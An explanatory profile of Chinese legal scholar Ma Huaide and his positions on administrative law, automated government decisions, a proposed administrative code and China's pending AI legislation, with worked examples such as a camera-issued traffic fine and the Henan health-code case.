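# Ma Huaide on administrative law and AI legislation in China

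## Who is Ma Huaide, and what influence does he have on Chinese law?

Ma Huaide (马怀德, born 1965) is a Chinese scholar of administrative law, which governs what state bodies may do, what procedures they must follow, and how people can challenge them. He is president of Renmin University of China in Beijing. From 2019 to 2025 he led China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), also in Beijing, and he had taught there since the 1990s. He helped draft several of the statutes that bind Chinese officials, and since at least 2018 he has written about what artificial intelligence means for administrative law. He has no vote on national legislation, and his influence comes from advising the people who write it.

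### Career

Ma comes from Xunhua County in Qinghai, a province in north-west China. He took a law degree at Peking University in 1988 and a doctorate at CUPL in 1993, according to CUPL's *Huaide Ma* (2022). The university describes him as the first person in China with a doctorate in administrative litigation law, which covers lawsuits against state bodies. A wiki biography, *Ma Huaide*, also lists a master's degree from CUPL in 1990. It says that after his doctorate he became a lecturer, then dean of the law school in 2002 and vice-president of the university in 2006.

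In October 2012 the China Administrative Law Research Association, the field's national body, held its first assembly and elected Ma president. More than 300 people attended, including scholars and Supreme People's Court staff, according to the university's *Ma Huaide Is Elected President of the CALRA* (2012). He was still president in March 2025, when the university posted *Huaide Ma* (2025). His current official biography, Renmin University of China's *Ma Huaide*, doesn't mention the post, so he may have since left it.

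The wiki biography dates his presidency of CUPL from May 2019 to October 2025. Official pages are consistent with those dates but do not confirm the final month. CUPL's *Ma Huaide observes and guides College primary-level teaching unit activity* (2019) lists him as still vice-president on 7 May 2019. Its *President Ma Huaide of CUPL Meets with Sergey M. Shakhray* (2025) describes him receiving a Russian law dean as president in April 2025. On 3 December 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, named him president of Renmin University at vice-ministerial rank, to replace Lin Shangli, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2025). The wiki biography dates the move to November and cites press reports of 28 November that the Party's central leadership had approved it.

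Many outdated web pages still list Ma as head of CUPL. By July 2026 its president was Lu Chunlong, who opened a conference that an education newspaper covered in *2026法治文明交流互鉴大会召开* (Li, Huang and Lin, 2026). One likely cause of the error is the university's English website, where Ma's *Greetings from the President* was still online in December 2025. Ma was at Renmin as recently as 27 November 2026, when he spoke at a forum of university presidents covered in *马怀德：推动人工智能与人文社会科学双向赋能* (Sun Jing 孙竞, 2026).

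### What administrative law does

Suppose a city inspector fines a shopkeeper for leaving goods on the pavement. The inspector's office needs a rule that permits the fine. It must also follow a procedure that includes telling her what she did wrong and under which rule, and hearing her answer. If she disagrees, she can ask a higher authority to reconsider the fine, or sue the office. The court examines whether the fine was lawful and can cancel it. If an unlawful fine has cost her money, she can claim compensation from the state.

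China built up these protections one statute at a time. The Administrative Litigation Law of April 1989 let citizens sue, and the State Compensation Law of May 1994 let them claim for losses. The Administrative Penalty Law, which covers fines, followed in March 1996. By then Chinese laws and regulations provided for more than 100 types of penalty with no common principles behind them, as Cai explained in *Introduction to the Administrative Penalty Law of China*. Article 3 of the National People's Congress' *Administrative Penalty Law of the People's Republic of China* (1996) made a penalty void if it had no legal basis or if the agency had ignored the legal procedure. Since a 2021 revision, procedural faults void a penalty only when they are serious and obvious.

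The same body of law also gives officials power. In 2020, China Daily reported that the draft revision would require agencies to publish the procedure and grounds for penalties, and to punish more heavily and with fewer formalities during emergencies such as epidemics. Much of the scholarship concerns the balance between officials' authority and protection for the people they regulate.

Chinese officials call the wider goal "rule-of-law government" (法治政府), meaning that the law sets the government's powers, procedures and liabilities in advance. The phrase is narrower than many foreign readers' understanding of "the rule of law" because it concerns the executive. Citizens cannot use the Administrative Litigation Law to sue a Communist Party committee. The Party has its own internal regulations, which Renmin University lists among Ma's research interests alongside administrative law.

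In *40 years of the rule of administrative law*, Ma and the legal scholar Kong Xiangwen (2018) divided the period after 1978 into four stages. In the first, up to 1985, administrative law recovered from the Cultural Revolution, which had cut off its early growth. From 1986 to 1996, the state focused on passing administrative statutes. From 1997, it adopted law-based governance as a basic policy and turned to how officials applied the law. Since 2013, in their account, it has tried to build law-based government together with a law-abiding state and society. The first lesson they drew was that reform had worked from the top down. They also described a habit of settling easier issues before harder ones, which helps to explain why China regulated fines and licences long before it had any general statute on administrative procedure.

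### The statutes he worked on

CUPL credits Ma with directly helping to draft five laws: the State Compensation Law (1994), the Administrative Penalty Law (1996), the Legislation Law (2000), the Administrative Licensing Law (2003) and the Administrative Coercion Law (2011), which governs measures such as seizing property. Renmin University names only the first two, as examples of several laws he helped draft. Both accounts come from his employers, and neither identifies the clauses he worked on. He was 28 and a year past his doctorate when the State Compensation Law passed, so he probably worked on it as a junior specialist.

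The legislature passed the Penalty Law in 1996, made small amendments in 2009 and 2017, and rewrote it substantially in 2021. None of his official biographies specifies the 1996 or the 2021 version. CUPL lists the five laws in the order in which China first passed them, which weakly suggests that "Administrative Penalty Law" there means the 1996 text. But the university wrote the list after the 2021 revision and may have meant both.

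Ma most likely worked on the 1996 text, but the evidence that he helped draft the revision is circumstantial. He led the national association of administrative lawyers while the revision was under way. On 19 June 2020 he also lectured on China's administrative legal system to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the permanent body that passes most Chinese statutes. The committee gave the revision its first reading that month. Ma was therefore close to the people making the decision, but this doesn't establish whether he helped draft the revision.

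### How a statute is made, and where he can act

The revision is well documented and followed the usual course. *《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》解读* reproduces a statement to the Standing Committee by Xu Anbiao, a deputy head of its Legislative Affairs Commission, which does much of the committee's drafting. In it, Xu described the early stages of the revision.

A statute normally begins as an item in a legislative plan. The Standing Committee adopts a plan for each five-year term, and both it and the State Council issue a legislative work plan every year. Getting an item into a plan can take a long time. From late 2012, nearly 200 NPC deputies and members of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), a national advisory body, asked for changes to the Penalty Law before the Standing Committee put the revision in its plan.

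Drafting comes next. A ministry often writes the first draft, but the Legislative Affairs Commission took on this one itself in 2018. Its staff visited six provinces and cities and held meetings with ministries, local congresses, scholars, lawyers and companies. They also used a neighbourhood contact point in Shanghai to reach the officials who issue penalties, and commissioned research on difficult questions. By October 2019 they had a draft to send out for comment.

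The Standing Committee then usually reads a bill three times, with months between the readings, and publishes the draft for public comment before it votes. (The full NPC, which meets each March, passes the most basic statutes itself, including the original Penalty Law in 1996.) Scholars propose changes between readings. After the first reading of the Penalty Law revision, Li Honglei, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published his proposals in a law journal article, *论我国行政处罚制度的完善* (2020). He credited the 1996 law with curbing disorderly and excessive penalties and introducing hearings, then asked for better rules on void penalties, time limits and hearings. The committee passed the revision in January 2021. A national AI statute, or the administrative code that some scholars want, would go through much the same stages.

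Ma has more ways to influence this process than most academics. He has belonged to the CPPCC's national committee since March 2023, and its members can submit proposals to get a subject onto the agenda. He is a vice-president of the China Law Society, the official national association of legal scholars, and chairs its academic committee. Officials can also consult him during drafting. CUPL's 2025 biography lists advisory posts with the Supreme People's Court, the national prosecutors' office, the state planning commission, several ministries and four provincial-level governments, and the wiki biography adds one with Beijing's police. Advising both officials who impose penalties and the country's highest court has given him practical knowledge that few critics outside the system can match, and ties to the bodies he writes about.

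None of these posts lets him vote on national laws. State bodies have to answer a CPPCC proposal but can decline it, and an expert at a drafting meeting cannot ensure that a clause stays in the text. Ma does vote in the Beijing Municipal People's Congress, where he is a deputy and a vice-chair of the legislative affairs committee. The congress's regulations apply only in the capital and may not contradict national statutes. But a city can try out a rule before the country adopts it, so the post matters somewhat more than its territory suggests.

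His most senior audience has been the Politburo, the Party's leadership body. He lectured to it in December 2005 on administrative reform and economic law. The invitation shows that the leadership regarded him as a reliable expert, but not that anyone took his advice.

### How to read his statements

Ma is president of Renmin, a state university, and deputy secretary of its Communist Party committee, under its secretary, Zhang Donggang. Much of what he says in public comes with those offices, and any president of Renmin would have given much the same speech as he did at the ceremony for new students in September 2026. He urged them to hold firm to their loyalty to the Party, as Hu Ruohan (胡若晗, 2026) reported in *中国人民大学2026—2027学年开学典礼在通州校区举行*.

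His legal speeches can also be hard to tell apart from policy. In December 2025 he gave a keynote at a national legal forum in Shenzhen. His main point, according to the university's published summary, *Ma Huaide delivers keynote speech at 2025 China Rule of Law Forum*, was the need for scientific legislation, strict enforcement, impartial justice and universal compliance with the law. Those four phrases have been a standard Party formula since 2012. On 11 December, a university mathematics department's Party committee issued a study reader, *数学科学学院党员学习材料* (2025), which includes a new instruction from Xi Jinping on governing by law and a Politburo review of rules on the Party's leadership of that work. Because Party members outside law were studying the same material, Ma's repetition of it gives little information about him.

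The 2018 article is more informative, though Ma and Kong use official language there too, such as the "pivotal minority", Xi's term for leading officials. They call for particular laws that China lacked: better legislation on how government bodies are organised, a statute on administrative procedure, and general principles for administrative law as a whole. They also treat the internet, big data and artificial intelligence as a challenge to administrative law theory. These are professional judgements that another administrative lawyer could dispute. Kong shares the credit for them, so the article is not evidence of Ma's thinking alone.

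A reader can distinguish Ma's own ideas from official positions by comparing his statements with earlier policy documents. If he repeats a phrase from them, he is reporting the official position, and perhaps signalling which part of it he thinks important. If he points to a gap in a named statute, or proposes a procedure that no earlier document contained, the idea is more likely to be his. The date of a statement matters because a scholar's suggestion can become government policy a few years later. Someone in his position seldom attacks government policy in public, so a lack of criticism is poor evidence that he agrees with it. Press-office summaries of speeches tend to keep the slogans and drop the legal detail, so his signed articles deserve more weight than news items about what he said.

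## What limits does he want on digital government and automated decisions?

Ma wants the ordinary rules of administrative law to bind officials when they use software. He is much less specific about automated administration (自动化行政), meaning official decisions that machines wholly or partly prepare or make. In his 2022 survey of the field, the detailed proposals on algorithms come from other scholars, and he doesn't say which he supports.

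### Digital rule-of-law government

The Communist Party and the State Council introduced the phrase "digital rule-of-law government" (数字法治政府) in August 2021, in their outline for building rule-of-law government from 2021 to 2025 (Dong Xiaowen and Hu Wen, 2022, *以法治化赋能数字政府建设*). The goal is to digitise government while keeping its digital activity within the law. Wang Bin (2023), in *自动化行政中算法的法律控制*, quotes the outline's main passage on the subject, under which officials should use the internet, big data and AI to promote lawful administration, integrate digitisation with the rule of law, and redesign how government works. The passage covers how technology can serve the law but sets no limits on the technology. In June 2022 the State Council also called for laws and regulations suited to digital government.

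Much of what Ma has written on the subject follows this official language. According to CUPL's publication notice, his book *政府何以法治* discusses how to achieve a government with seven qualities, one of which is being "intelligent and efficient". The outline lists the same seven. In a 2024 journal article, *法治政府的时代面向*, he called for a better combination of digital government and law-based government. He proposed stronger central planning, targeted solutions to the main problems, and regular evaluation so that the government can adjust its measures.

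Ma's 2022 review of the previous year's scholarship, *关照时代命题的行政法学*, written with Li Ce when both were at CUPL, is more independent. They thought research on digital rule-of-law government was valuable, but found some of it hollow and inflated. In their view, digitisation matters to administrative law mainly as a tool, and scholars should not treat it as the purpose. They asked researchers to study real cases instead of imagined futures, and to connect their work to established theory. They even suggested that leading law journals publish fewer articles on the topic to leave room for basic theory and codification, advice that probably reflects their own judgement.

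Others have made the same complaint. Deng (2024) criticised "fast-food-style" research on digital rule-of-law government and a bias towards technology in the theory behind it. But Ma's emphasis has varied. In a 2018 article, he and Kong Xiangwen called digital technology a challenge to administrative law theory, which suggests they saw it as more than a new tool. The two positions are compatible if technology raises new questions that old principles can answer, which seems to be Ma's view. He wrote both articles with co-authors, so the difference may partly reflect their views.

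### What he says about automated decisions

Ma and Li summarise several proposals for limiting algorithms in their review's section on digital government. Zhan Penghe would allow full automation only where the legal rule suits it and officials can control the technology. Zha Yunfei argued that software may assist an official's discretion, but that no theory justifies letting it replace the official. Zhang Xin wanted a broader right not to be bound by automated decisions, with information beforehand, participation during the process and remedies afterwards.

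These may not be Ma's own views, though a reader could easily take them for his. He and Li give no verdict of their own on automated decisions, whereas elsewhere in the article they often follow a summary with one. For example, after describing a dispute over whether bodies that review complaints should also be defendants in court, they conclude that the practice does more harm than good and should end.

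Two points are more clearly his. He and Li restate the general principle that officials must do what the law requires and may do only what it authorises. This would mean that an agency cannot gain a power by buying software, although they do not draw that conclusion themselves. They also say that when the government releases its data for the public to use, it must control the risks to personal information, but they do not discuss when one agency may pass a person's records to another.

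The review contains no proposal of Ma's own on notice, reasons, the right to be heard or human review in automated cases, or on who is liable for software errors. His article on what digital rule-of-law government means, its principles and how to build it (*数字法治政府的内涵特征、基本原则及建设路径*) may go further. Several of these safeguards already exist in the Administrative Penalty Law, which he helped to draft, and a routine traffic fine shows how well they work when decisions are automated.

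### A fine from a roadside camera

A roadside camera might photograph a car crossing a solid white line without showing the ambulance that the driver was letting pass. Article 41 of the 2021 Administrative Penalty Law covers such evidence.

The police may use the camera only under a law or an administrative regulation, a rule issued by the State Council. They must first check it for legal and technical compliance. It must meet technical standards, be reasonably placed and be clearly marked, and the police must publish its location.

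Next, they must review the record, which has to be true, clear, complete and accurate. They cannot use it as evidence without reviewing it. This photograph would probably pass, because the car did cross the line.

The police must then promptly notify the driver and make it easy to look up the record and respond. Before they decide, Article 44 also requires them to explain what penalty they propose, the facts and legal basis for it, and the driver's rights.

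At this point the driver can object and describe the ambulance. Article 41 forbids the police from restricting this right, openly or in disguise. They must consider the explanation, and they may not increase the fine because the driver argued. An official might check another camera, see the ambulance and drop the case. If the police impose the fine anyway, the driver can ask for reconsideration or sue.

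In *数字行政与行政职权配置的变革逻辑* (2025), Peking University law professor Wang Xixin describes traffic cameras already in use that identify, document and review violations without human involvement. Software can still notify drivers fairly well by sending them a photograph, the rule and the proposed fine. Review is weaker, because a program can check whether a number plate is legible, but the system is then checking its own evidence. Article 41 requires "the agency" to review the record and does not specify that a person must do it.

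The right to be heard is the safeguard that fails. In *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应*, Zhang Qingbo (2025), of Zhongnan University of Economics and Law, explains two ways this can happen. The system may issue its decision instantly, before anyone can respond, or it may invite a response but be unable to process its meaning. The driver might find that the online form has no place to explain about an ambulance. Reconsideration can still correct the mistake, but only after the fine, and many people will pay a small fine to avoid the trouble.

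Adding an official to the process may not solve this. Zhang warns that officials may trust the system so much that they assume it has completed every required step. An official who approves hundreds of fines without opening the objections provides little protection.

Automated enforcement also has a gap in its legal authority. Li Qing (2023), in *论自动化行政的正当性基础*, distinguished cameras that collect evidence from platforms that automatically impose penalties. Article 41 covers the cameras but not the automatic penalties. According to Li Qing, the traffic police introduced both on their own initiative, and formal rules confirmed the practice only after it had spread. Li Qing would let an agency approve a system that stays within the agency's existing authority. If software replaces an official in imposing a burden, as with an automatic traffic fine, the agency would need new authority under the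 legislation that created the power. Ma's principle that officials may do nothing without legal authority is similarly hard to reconcile with letting the police automate first and obtain the rules later.

Ma has been more specific about the last stage, reconsideration. In the review, he and Li called a lack of public trust its main problem. They also summarised a 2021 article in which Ma proposed phasing out the system that let higher-level departments in the same field hear complaints against those below them, and eventually moving towards administrative courts. The driver's complaint would then go to a reviewer outside the police. A 2023 revision of the Administrative Reconsideration Law made local governments responsible for most complaints against their own departments, including the police. Ma did not make his proposal with automation in mind, but it may be his most useful contribution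 to the problem, because an outside reviewer helps whether a person or a program issued the fine.

### The Henan health codes

In 2022, depositors at several rural banks in Henan province could not withdraw their money. When some travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand it, their health codes turned red. These codes were colour-coded phone passes that China used during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a red one could keep a person off public transport and out of public buildings. In June, Zhengzhou's disciplinary authorities found that city officials had arranged red codes for 1,317 depositors, and punished five officials.

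Officials misused a digital system in this case, and human review of the codes would not have prevented it, because the officials in charge wanted them red. The depositors needed a firm limit on what officials could use the system for, and a quick way to challenge a code. Under Zhang's rules on data, agencies should use personal information only for the purpose for which they collected it, or for a closely related one. For instance, food safety inspectors should not routinely pass what they collect to officers who police street trading. To share data for an unrelated purpose, an agency would need authority from a law or administrative regulation, or an important public interest that it could not serve less intrusively, and keeping protesters out of a city would not qualify.

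Liang Xin and Liu Tianying (2024) studied the reaction in 9,328 posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. They found that public anger grew quickly, influential users led the negative comments, and attention was concentrated in richer regions. They called for clearer limits on algorithmic power and measures to stop officials from using delegated tools for their own ends. Because Weibo is censored, the posts are a rough guide to public opinion, but they show that the case alarmed many people who had no money in these banks.

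Some officials were disciplined, but discipline alone does not give a depositor compensation or a ruling that the red code was unlawful. Ma has no known published comment on the case. He and Li submitted their review in May 2022, before the scandal broke, so we cannot infer his view from the fact that the review does not mention it.

### Would better procedures be enough?

Zhang thinks notice and hearings are necessary, but would also bar software from making some decisions. Software should not order administrative detention, in which the police lock someone up without a criminal trial. It also should not make decisions that involve discretion or an uncertain legal standard, because a person needs to weigh the particular case. Zhang points to Germany, which excludes discretionary decisions from full automation, and to Finland, which requires officials to set the rules in advance and prohibits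 machine learning.

Where software is allowed to decide, Zhang wants people to be able to refuse automation when the stakes are high, such as a large fine, the closure of a business or a ban from a profession. The legal basis would be Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law. Agencies would also publish a list of their automated decisions and justify each one. The driver with the small fine probably could not refuse automation, but could insist that a person consider the objection. That seems sensible because human review takes time and agencies cannot provide it everywhere, but a right to refuse mainly helps people who know they have it.

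Qi Yanping is more optimistic about automation, arguing in *行政法治的数智化法理* (2025) that replacing face-to-face enforcement with a screen continues a long effort to make enforcement less subjective. Qi's conditions include reliable systems, a scientific scale for grading discretion, and public agreement on turning legal rules into code. Zhang doubts that such a scale could capture the details that distinguish one case from another. The ambulance example supports Zhang, although a well-designed system could at least refer such a case to a person.

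Tang Anran (2025), a legal researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, raises a different problem. A machine-learning system applies the pattern it has learned to everyone, so it makes individual decisions and general rules at the same time. A hearing may cancel one driver's fine but leave the pattern in place for the next driver. Better notices and hearings are therefore not enough, and Tang wants someone to review whether the rule itself is lawful and fairly balances official power and private rights.

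Wang Xixin argues that shared data and software can shift decision-making power within and beyond the government without any change in the law. When officials worked on paper, the path of a document showed who had made a decision and who was responsible for it. With digital systems, power can move to a private contractor who decides how to translate a legal rule into code, a higher-level agency whose approval platform leaves local offices little choice but to follow its policy, or a department that controls data others need. Wang cites a Danish test for outsourcing, under which a contractor may build a system if its programmers cannot settle any legal question in the process. If they can, and the agency doesn't understand or control the result, the agency needs explicit legal authority to hand over the work. More generally, Wang wants lawmakers to identify where power has gathered in practice,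 then either authorise it with clear duties or reduce it.

This is a serious objection to treating digitisation mainly as a tool. Wang is criticising an older doctrine that an agency's internal technology hardly matters to the law as long as its official functions stay the same, and Ma and Li's position comes close to it. But their review partly answers this objection. They describe the law on how government is organised as the starting point for rule-of-law government, and complain that scholars neglect it. They want the law to fix each body's functions, powers, procedures and responsibilities. If lawmakers applied that to data centres and government platforms, they would do much of what Wang asks, though Ma and Li do not make this connection.

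The most far-reaching criticism comes from Michelle Miao, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. In *Rule by Algorithm* (2025), she argues that the Chinese state increasingly uses algorithms to do the work of law. In her account, they help the leadership control lower officials, let the state monitor and influence behaviour in real time, and make political choices look like neutral technical ones. She argues that algorithms supplement law in routine matters and bypass it in politically sensitive ones.

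The traffic fine and the red codes fit that division well, but the evidence does not match it exactly. In Henan, officials overrode the health system's criteria, so the algorithm was not really in control. Miao's other main example is social credit, a group of local and departmental schemes that reward or restrict people and companies according to their records. She describes the penalties as automated, but one of the best-known, the blacklist of people who ignore court judgments, begins with a court's decision.

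Still, procedural rules are a weak answer to Miao's main point, because they apply only once the law classes an official act as one that requires them. Ma and Li define a penalty as a sanction for breaking administrative rules. The Henan depositors had broken none, so under that definition their red codes would not be penalties and the Penalty Law's safeguards would not apply. However, Ma has also proposed replacing the law's list of specific penalties with broad categories, including penalties that damage a person's reputation. This could bring some public blacklists within the law.

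Zhang, Tang, Wang and Miao all published these arguments in 2025, and Ma has no known published reply to any of them. His general principles would support a broader rule that officials owe people notice, reasons and a hearing whenever a decision seriously burdens them, whatever form it takes. China has no general statute on administrative procedure that requires this, which is one argument for the administrative code he wants.

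## Does China need a comprehensive AI law, an administrative code, or both?

Ma wants an administrative code (行政基本法典), a single statute containing the general rules of Chinese administrative law, and he argued for one in 2022. He has no known public position on a comprehensive AI law, a single national statute covering AI as a whole. The government has promised to speed up the AI law, while the code has made little visible progress. The two statutes would do different jobs, and if a government office used software to help decide a benefit claim and wrongly refused it, the claimant would need both.

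### What Ma has said about an AI law

There is no known speech, interview or article, from his years at CUPL or since his move to Renmin, in which Ma says whether China should pass a comprehensive AI law, when, or in what form. He may have done so in a CPPCC proposal, as these often go unpublished. According to CUPL's notice of his book, he sits on the CPPCC's committee for education, science, health and sport, a natural place to raise the subject.

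Ma has probably come closest to addressing this question in his 2018 article with Kong Xiangwen. They discussed AI, but none of the statutes they called for was about it. The article is weak evidence of what he thinks now, because it came out before China's rules on algorithms and generative AI.

In March 2024, while Ma was president of CUPL, a group of legal academics led by CUPL professor Zhang Linghan published a "scholars' draft" (学者建议稿) of the *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. The group also included Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law. The draft has no official status, and Ma's position at the university doesn't show that he agreed with it.

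CUPL's vice-president, Shi Jianzhong, called in Legal Daily on 24 December 2025 for progress on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025). Ma had left CUPL for Renmin by then.

### How far the AI law has got

China already regulates AI through many separate instruments. In a People's Daily commentary, *读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”*, Gu Yekai (2026) listed statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, ministry rules on generative AI, a policy document on AI agents, and ethics guidelines. Other ministry rules cover recommendation algorithms and synthetic media such as deepfakes.

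Ministry rules rank below statutes, which limits the penalties they can create. Where no statute or State Council regulation covers a subject, the Administrative Penalty Law lets a ministry's rules provide for warnings, public criticism and limited fines. The rules cannot create heavier penalties, such as closing a business, so heavier penalties for AI companies would need a higher-ranking law.

The courts have filled some gaps. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on AI disputes, which Xinhua's *法治护航 让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) summarised. Under the opinion, anyone who trains a system on a person's voice without consent and produces a recognisable imitation infringes that person's rights. A provider is liable for its chatbot's false and damaging statements about someone if it fails to act promptly after that person complains. The opinion concerns civil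 disputes, so it does little for people challenging an official decision.

Two legislative work plans published on 11 May 2026 put a general AI statute on the agenda. Chen Lei (2026) quoted both in a Legal Daily interview, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*. In its plan, the State Council called for faster comprehensive legislation on the "healthy development" of AI, alongside rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. The NPC Standing Committee was more cautious, asking the bodies concerned to press on with research and drafting and saying it would schedule a review if circumstances allowed.

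Officials have since repeated the promise without giving a date. On 31 July, Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, said it would speed up work on an AI law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). On 3 November, another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the remark the next day and noted that China still had no national AI statute.

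There is no known official draft of an AI law. The proposed agenda for the Standing Committee's session of 2–6 November included bills on finance, state assets and Antarctica, but none on AI, according to Yicai's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议于11月2日至6日在北京举行* (2026). Zhejiang University published another academic draft in October. Because bills usually go through three readings, an AI law is unlikely before the second half of 2027, even if the government produces a draft soon.

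### A general law now, or later?

Most Chinese legal scholars who work on AI want faster legislation, according to the editors' introduction to *人工智能法* (2024), a forum by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues. The editors added that scholars still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and specific rules.

At a conference on 20 September 2026, Li Shuguang, dean of Tianjin University's law school, called for faster drafting of a "basic law" on AI, as Chen Bin (2026) reported in *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题*. Li argued that AI has moved from processing information to acting in the world. He wants rules on how AI agents identify themselves, who authorises them, what records they keep and how people control them. He would judge a system's risk by what it can do as well as where people use it. This is a good argument for a general statute, because the same agent might buy goods, sign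 contracts and move money, and no single sector's regulator would be responsible for all of that.

Zhi Zhenfeng, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, favors writing rules for particular sectors first and a general law when conditions are ripe. In Chen Lei's interview, he said that China has experience with short, quick laws for specific problems, that uses of AI differ so much that a law covering all of them could end up as empty principles, and that court cases and local experiments can supply evidence for a later national law. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the state magazine Outlook, similarly describes local rules as a way to explore the path for future AI safety regulation. Ma could take part in a local experiment through his seat in Beijing's congress, though he has no known AI proposal there.

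Zhi's test for when to legislate is hard to apply. He says lawmakers must first understand how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how the present rules work, but AI changes so quickly that they could always claim to need more time. His warning about vague laws is fair, though. The maker of a medical system would learn very little about what to test from a general duty to keep AI "safe and controllable".

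In the same interview, Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school, favours a statute that would avoid this problem by concentrating on a two-part framework. One part would identify the social values and interests that everyone in the industry must consider, and the other would set out who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. Ministries could then update the technical rules without amending the statute. This seems the most practical approach, because lawmakers can decide who approves a system before they know what it will look like.

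The disagreement is also narrower than it looks. Over the next three to five years, Zhi wants higher-ranking legal rules on algorithm registration, transparency and safety assessments, and a clear division of liability between developers, providers and users. A general AI law would probably contain much of this. The State Council and the NDRC propose working on the general law and the specific rules at the same time.

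The scholars' draft suggests what a full statute might contain. It makes developers, providers and users liable for misuse in various situations, allows training on copyrighted material in most cases, and protects some content that people create with AI. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, adds that the draft covers both public and private use, pays special attention to "critical AI", and includes penalties. Because the draft covers public bodies, an AI law could also bind the officials whom Ma's code would regulate.

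### Why Ma wants an administrative code

China adopted its Civil Code in 2020, the first Chinese statute since 1949 to be called a code. That November, Xi Jinping called for more codes in fields that were ready for them. In its work plan for 2021, the NPC Standing Committee proposed looking into starting work on codes for the environment, education and general administrative law.

In *中国行政法典的时代需求与制度供给*, published in Peking University's law journal, Ma (2022) argued that China needs an administrative code to complete its system of legal rules and build rule-of-law government, and that a code would better protect people and organisations. He added that it would modernise governance and offer the world a Chinese model. These last two reasons follow official language closely and would support almost any large legal reform.

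The more practical reason for an administrative code is protection. An official act that falls outside the separate statutes on penalties, licences and coercive measures may be subject to few general rules, as with the red health codes in Henan. An administrative code could supply those rules, though Ma did not make his argument with health codes or AI in mind.

He also argued that China was ready. The leadership had made the political decision, existing statutes provided practical experience, and administrative lawyers had worked on the theory for years. Drafters could learn from the Civil Code and from other countries.

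Ma prefers what he calls the "basic code" model. It would bring together the rules common to all of administrative law and leave subjects such as tax, policing and education to their own statutes. Drafters would have to settle how the code relates to those statutes, and to existing general ones such as the Penalty Law. A basic code is more ambitious than a statute on procedure alone, but much more manageable than a code containing every rule that officials apply.

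### What would go into it?

In his summary of the article, Ma does not list the code's parts or say where digital government would go. He may do so in another article, *行政基本法典模式、内容与框架*, which is about the code's model, content and framework.

Yang Weidong (2021), then also at CUPL, set out a detailed plan in *基本行政法典的确立、定位与架构*. His basic code would have six parts:

- general provisions
- administrative organisation
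- administrative activities
- procedure and public access to information
- supervision of officials
- remedies

Yang calls the wider project "1+S+F", with a basic code at its head and separate codes for particular fields when those fields are ready. Some of these field codes would change the substance of the law, while others would mainly organize existing rules. Ma's preference for a basic code is close to this, but the six parts are Yang's.

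Rules on digital government could fit into several parts of an administrative code. Rules on when software may decide would belong with administrative activities, and the right to an explanation would belong with procedure. The organisation part could say who is responsible when one agency runs a platform that others must use. Spreading the rules this way would be better than adding a separate digital part, because a citizen needs the same basic protection whether an official uses paper or software. Ma has not said which he would choose. His 2022 review with Li Ce lists codification and digital rule-of-law government as separate research subjects.

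Supporters of a code also disagree about its main purpose. Yang would organise it around controlling official power, while Zhang Zhiyuan, in *中国行政基本法典编纂的理论共识*, would give citizens' rights equal weight. He Haibo (2024), of Tsinghua University, goes further in *行政权利论* and proposes a chapter listing those rights, including rights to participation in decisions, state benefits, fair procedure and a remedy. This would make the code easier for citizens to use, because someone refused help could point to their own right without first working out which duty the office had broken.

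### Is it too early?

Yang acknowledged that many legal scholars still thought administrative law could not be codified, and that there were few foreign examples to follow. Li Longxian (2024), of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, supports codification but warns in *行政总则法的生成逻辑* that rushing it would be like pulling up seedlings to make them grow.

Li's objection concerns a drafting method called "extracting the common factor". Drafters take a rule that appears in several statutes, such as a duty to hear the person affected, and move it to the front of the code so that it applies to all of them. Li thinks this can produce a list of shared rules without a coherent system behind them. For example, a hearing before a fine and a hearing before a planning decision may have the same name but serve different purposes. Li would first distil the most basic common rules into a statute,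 develop that into a fuller general part, and coordinate it with a law on administrative procedure, leaving a complete code for later.

Ma and Kong's 2018 history gives Li's approach some support, since they found that Chinese administrative law had usually settled easier questions before harder ones. Ma could reply that China has already done the preparatory work through three decades of separate statutes. The disagreement is partly about whether those statutes share enough principles to be combined now or are only superficially similar.

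Events since 2021 better support Li's caution. The environmental code, from the same work plan, went before the full NPC in March 2026. The administrative code was absent from the Standing Committee's proposed agenda that November, and it is unclear whether official drafting has begun. Guan Baoying (2024) wrote in *论行政基本法典制定对《民法典》立法技术的吸收* that the NPC had put the project in its legislative plan and that most scholars supported it. But the 2021 plan included only a commitment to study starting the work. In *中国行政法典的宪法基础*, Ma's former co-author Li Ce (2025) was still urging lawmakers to compile a code as soon as possible.

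An administrative code would restrict every agency, so even with good scholarship behind it, it could face more resistance inside the government than an environmental code. Slow progress therefore does not prove that the idea is premature.

### One welfare claim under two statutes

Suppose a county office buys an AI system to screen claims for the minimum living allowance, a cash benefit for poor households. The system checks applicants against vehicle, property and bank records. When a widow applies, it flags a van registered in her name. Her brother paid for the van and only he drives it, but the office refuses her claim because of the flag.

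Ma has not said what an AI law should cover in such a case and what an administrative code should cover. The table shows one possible division, based on the proposals above.

| Problem | What an AI law could require | What a code could require |
|---|---|---|
| The system treats registration as proof of wealth | The developer tests for this error and corrects it | The office checks the facts before relying on the warning |
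| The office cannot explain the warning | The supplier provides records and clear documentation | The office gives the widow reasons specific to her claim |
| Nobody has asked about her brother | The supplier designs the system so that officials can add information | The office lets her respond before it decides |
| The refusal is wrong | The developer or supplier pays for harm caused by a defect | A reviewer or court can cancel the refusal and order a new decision |

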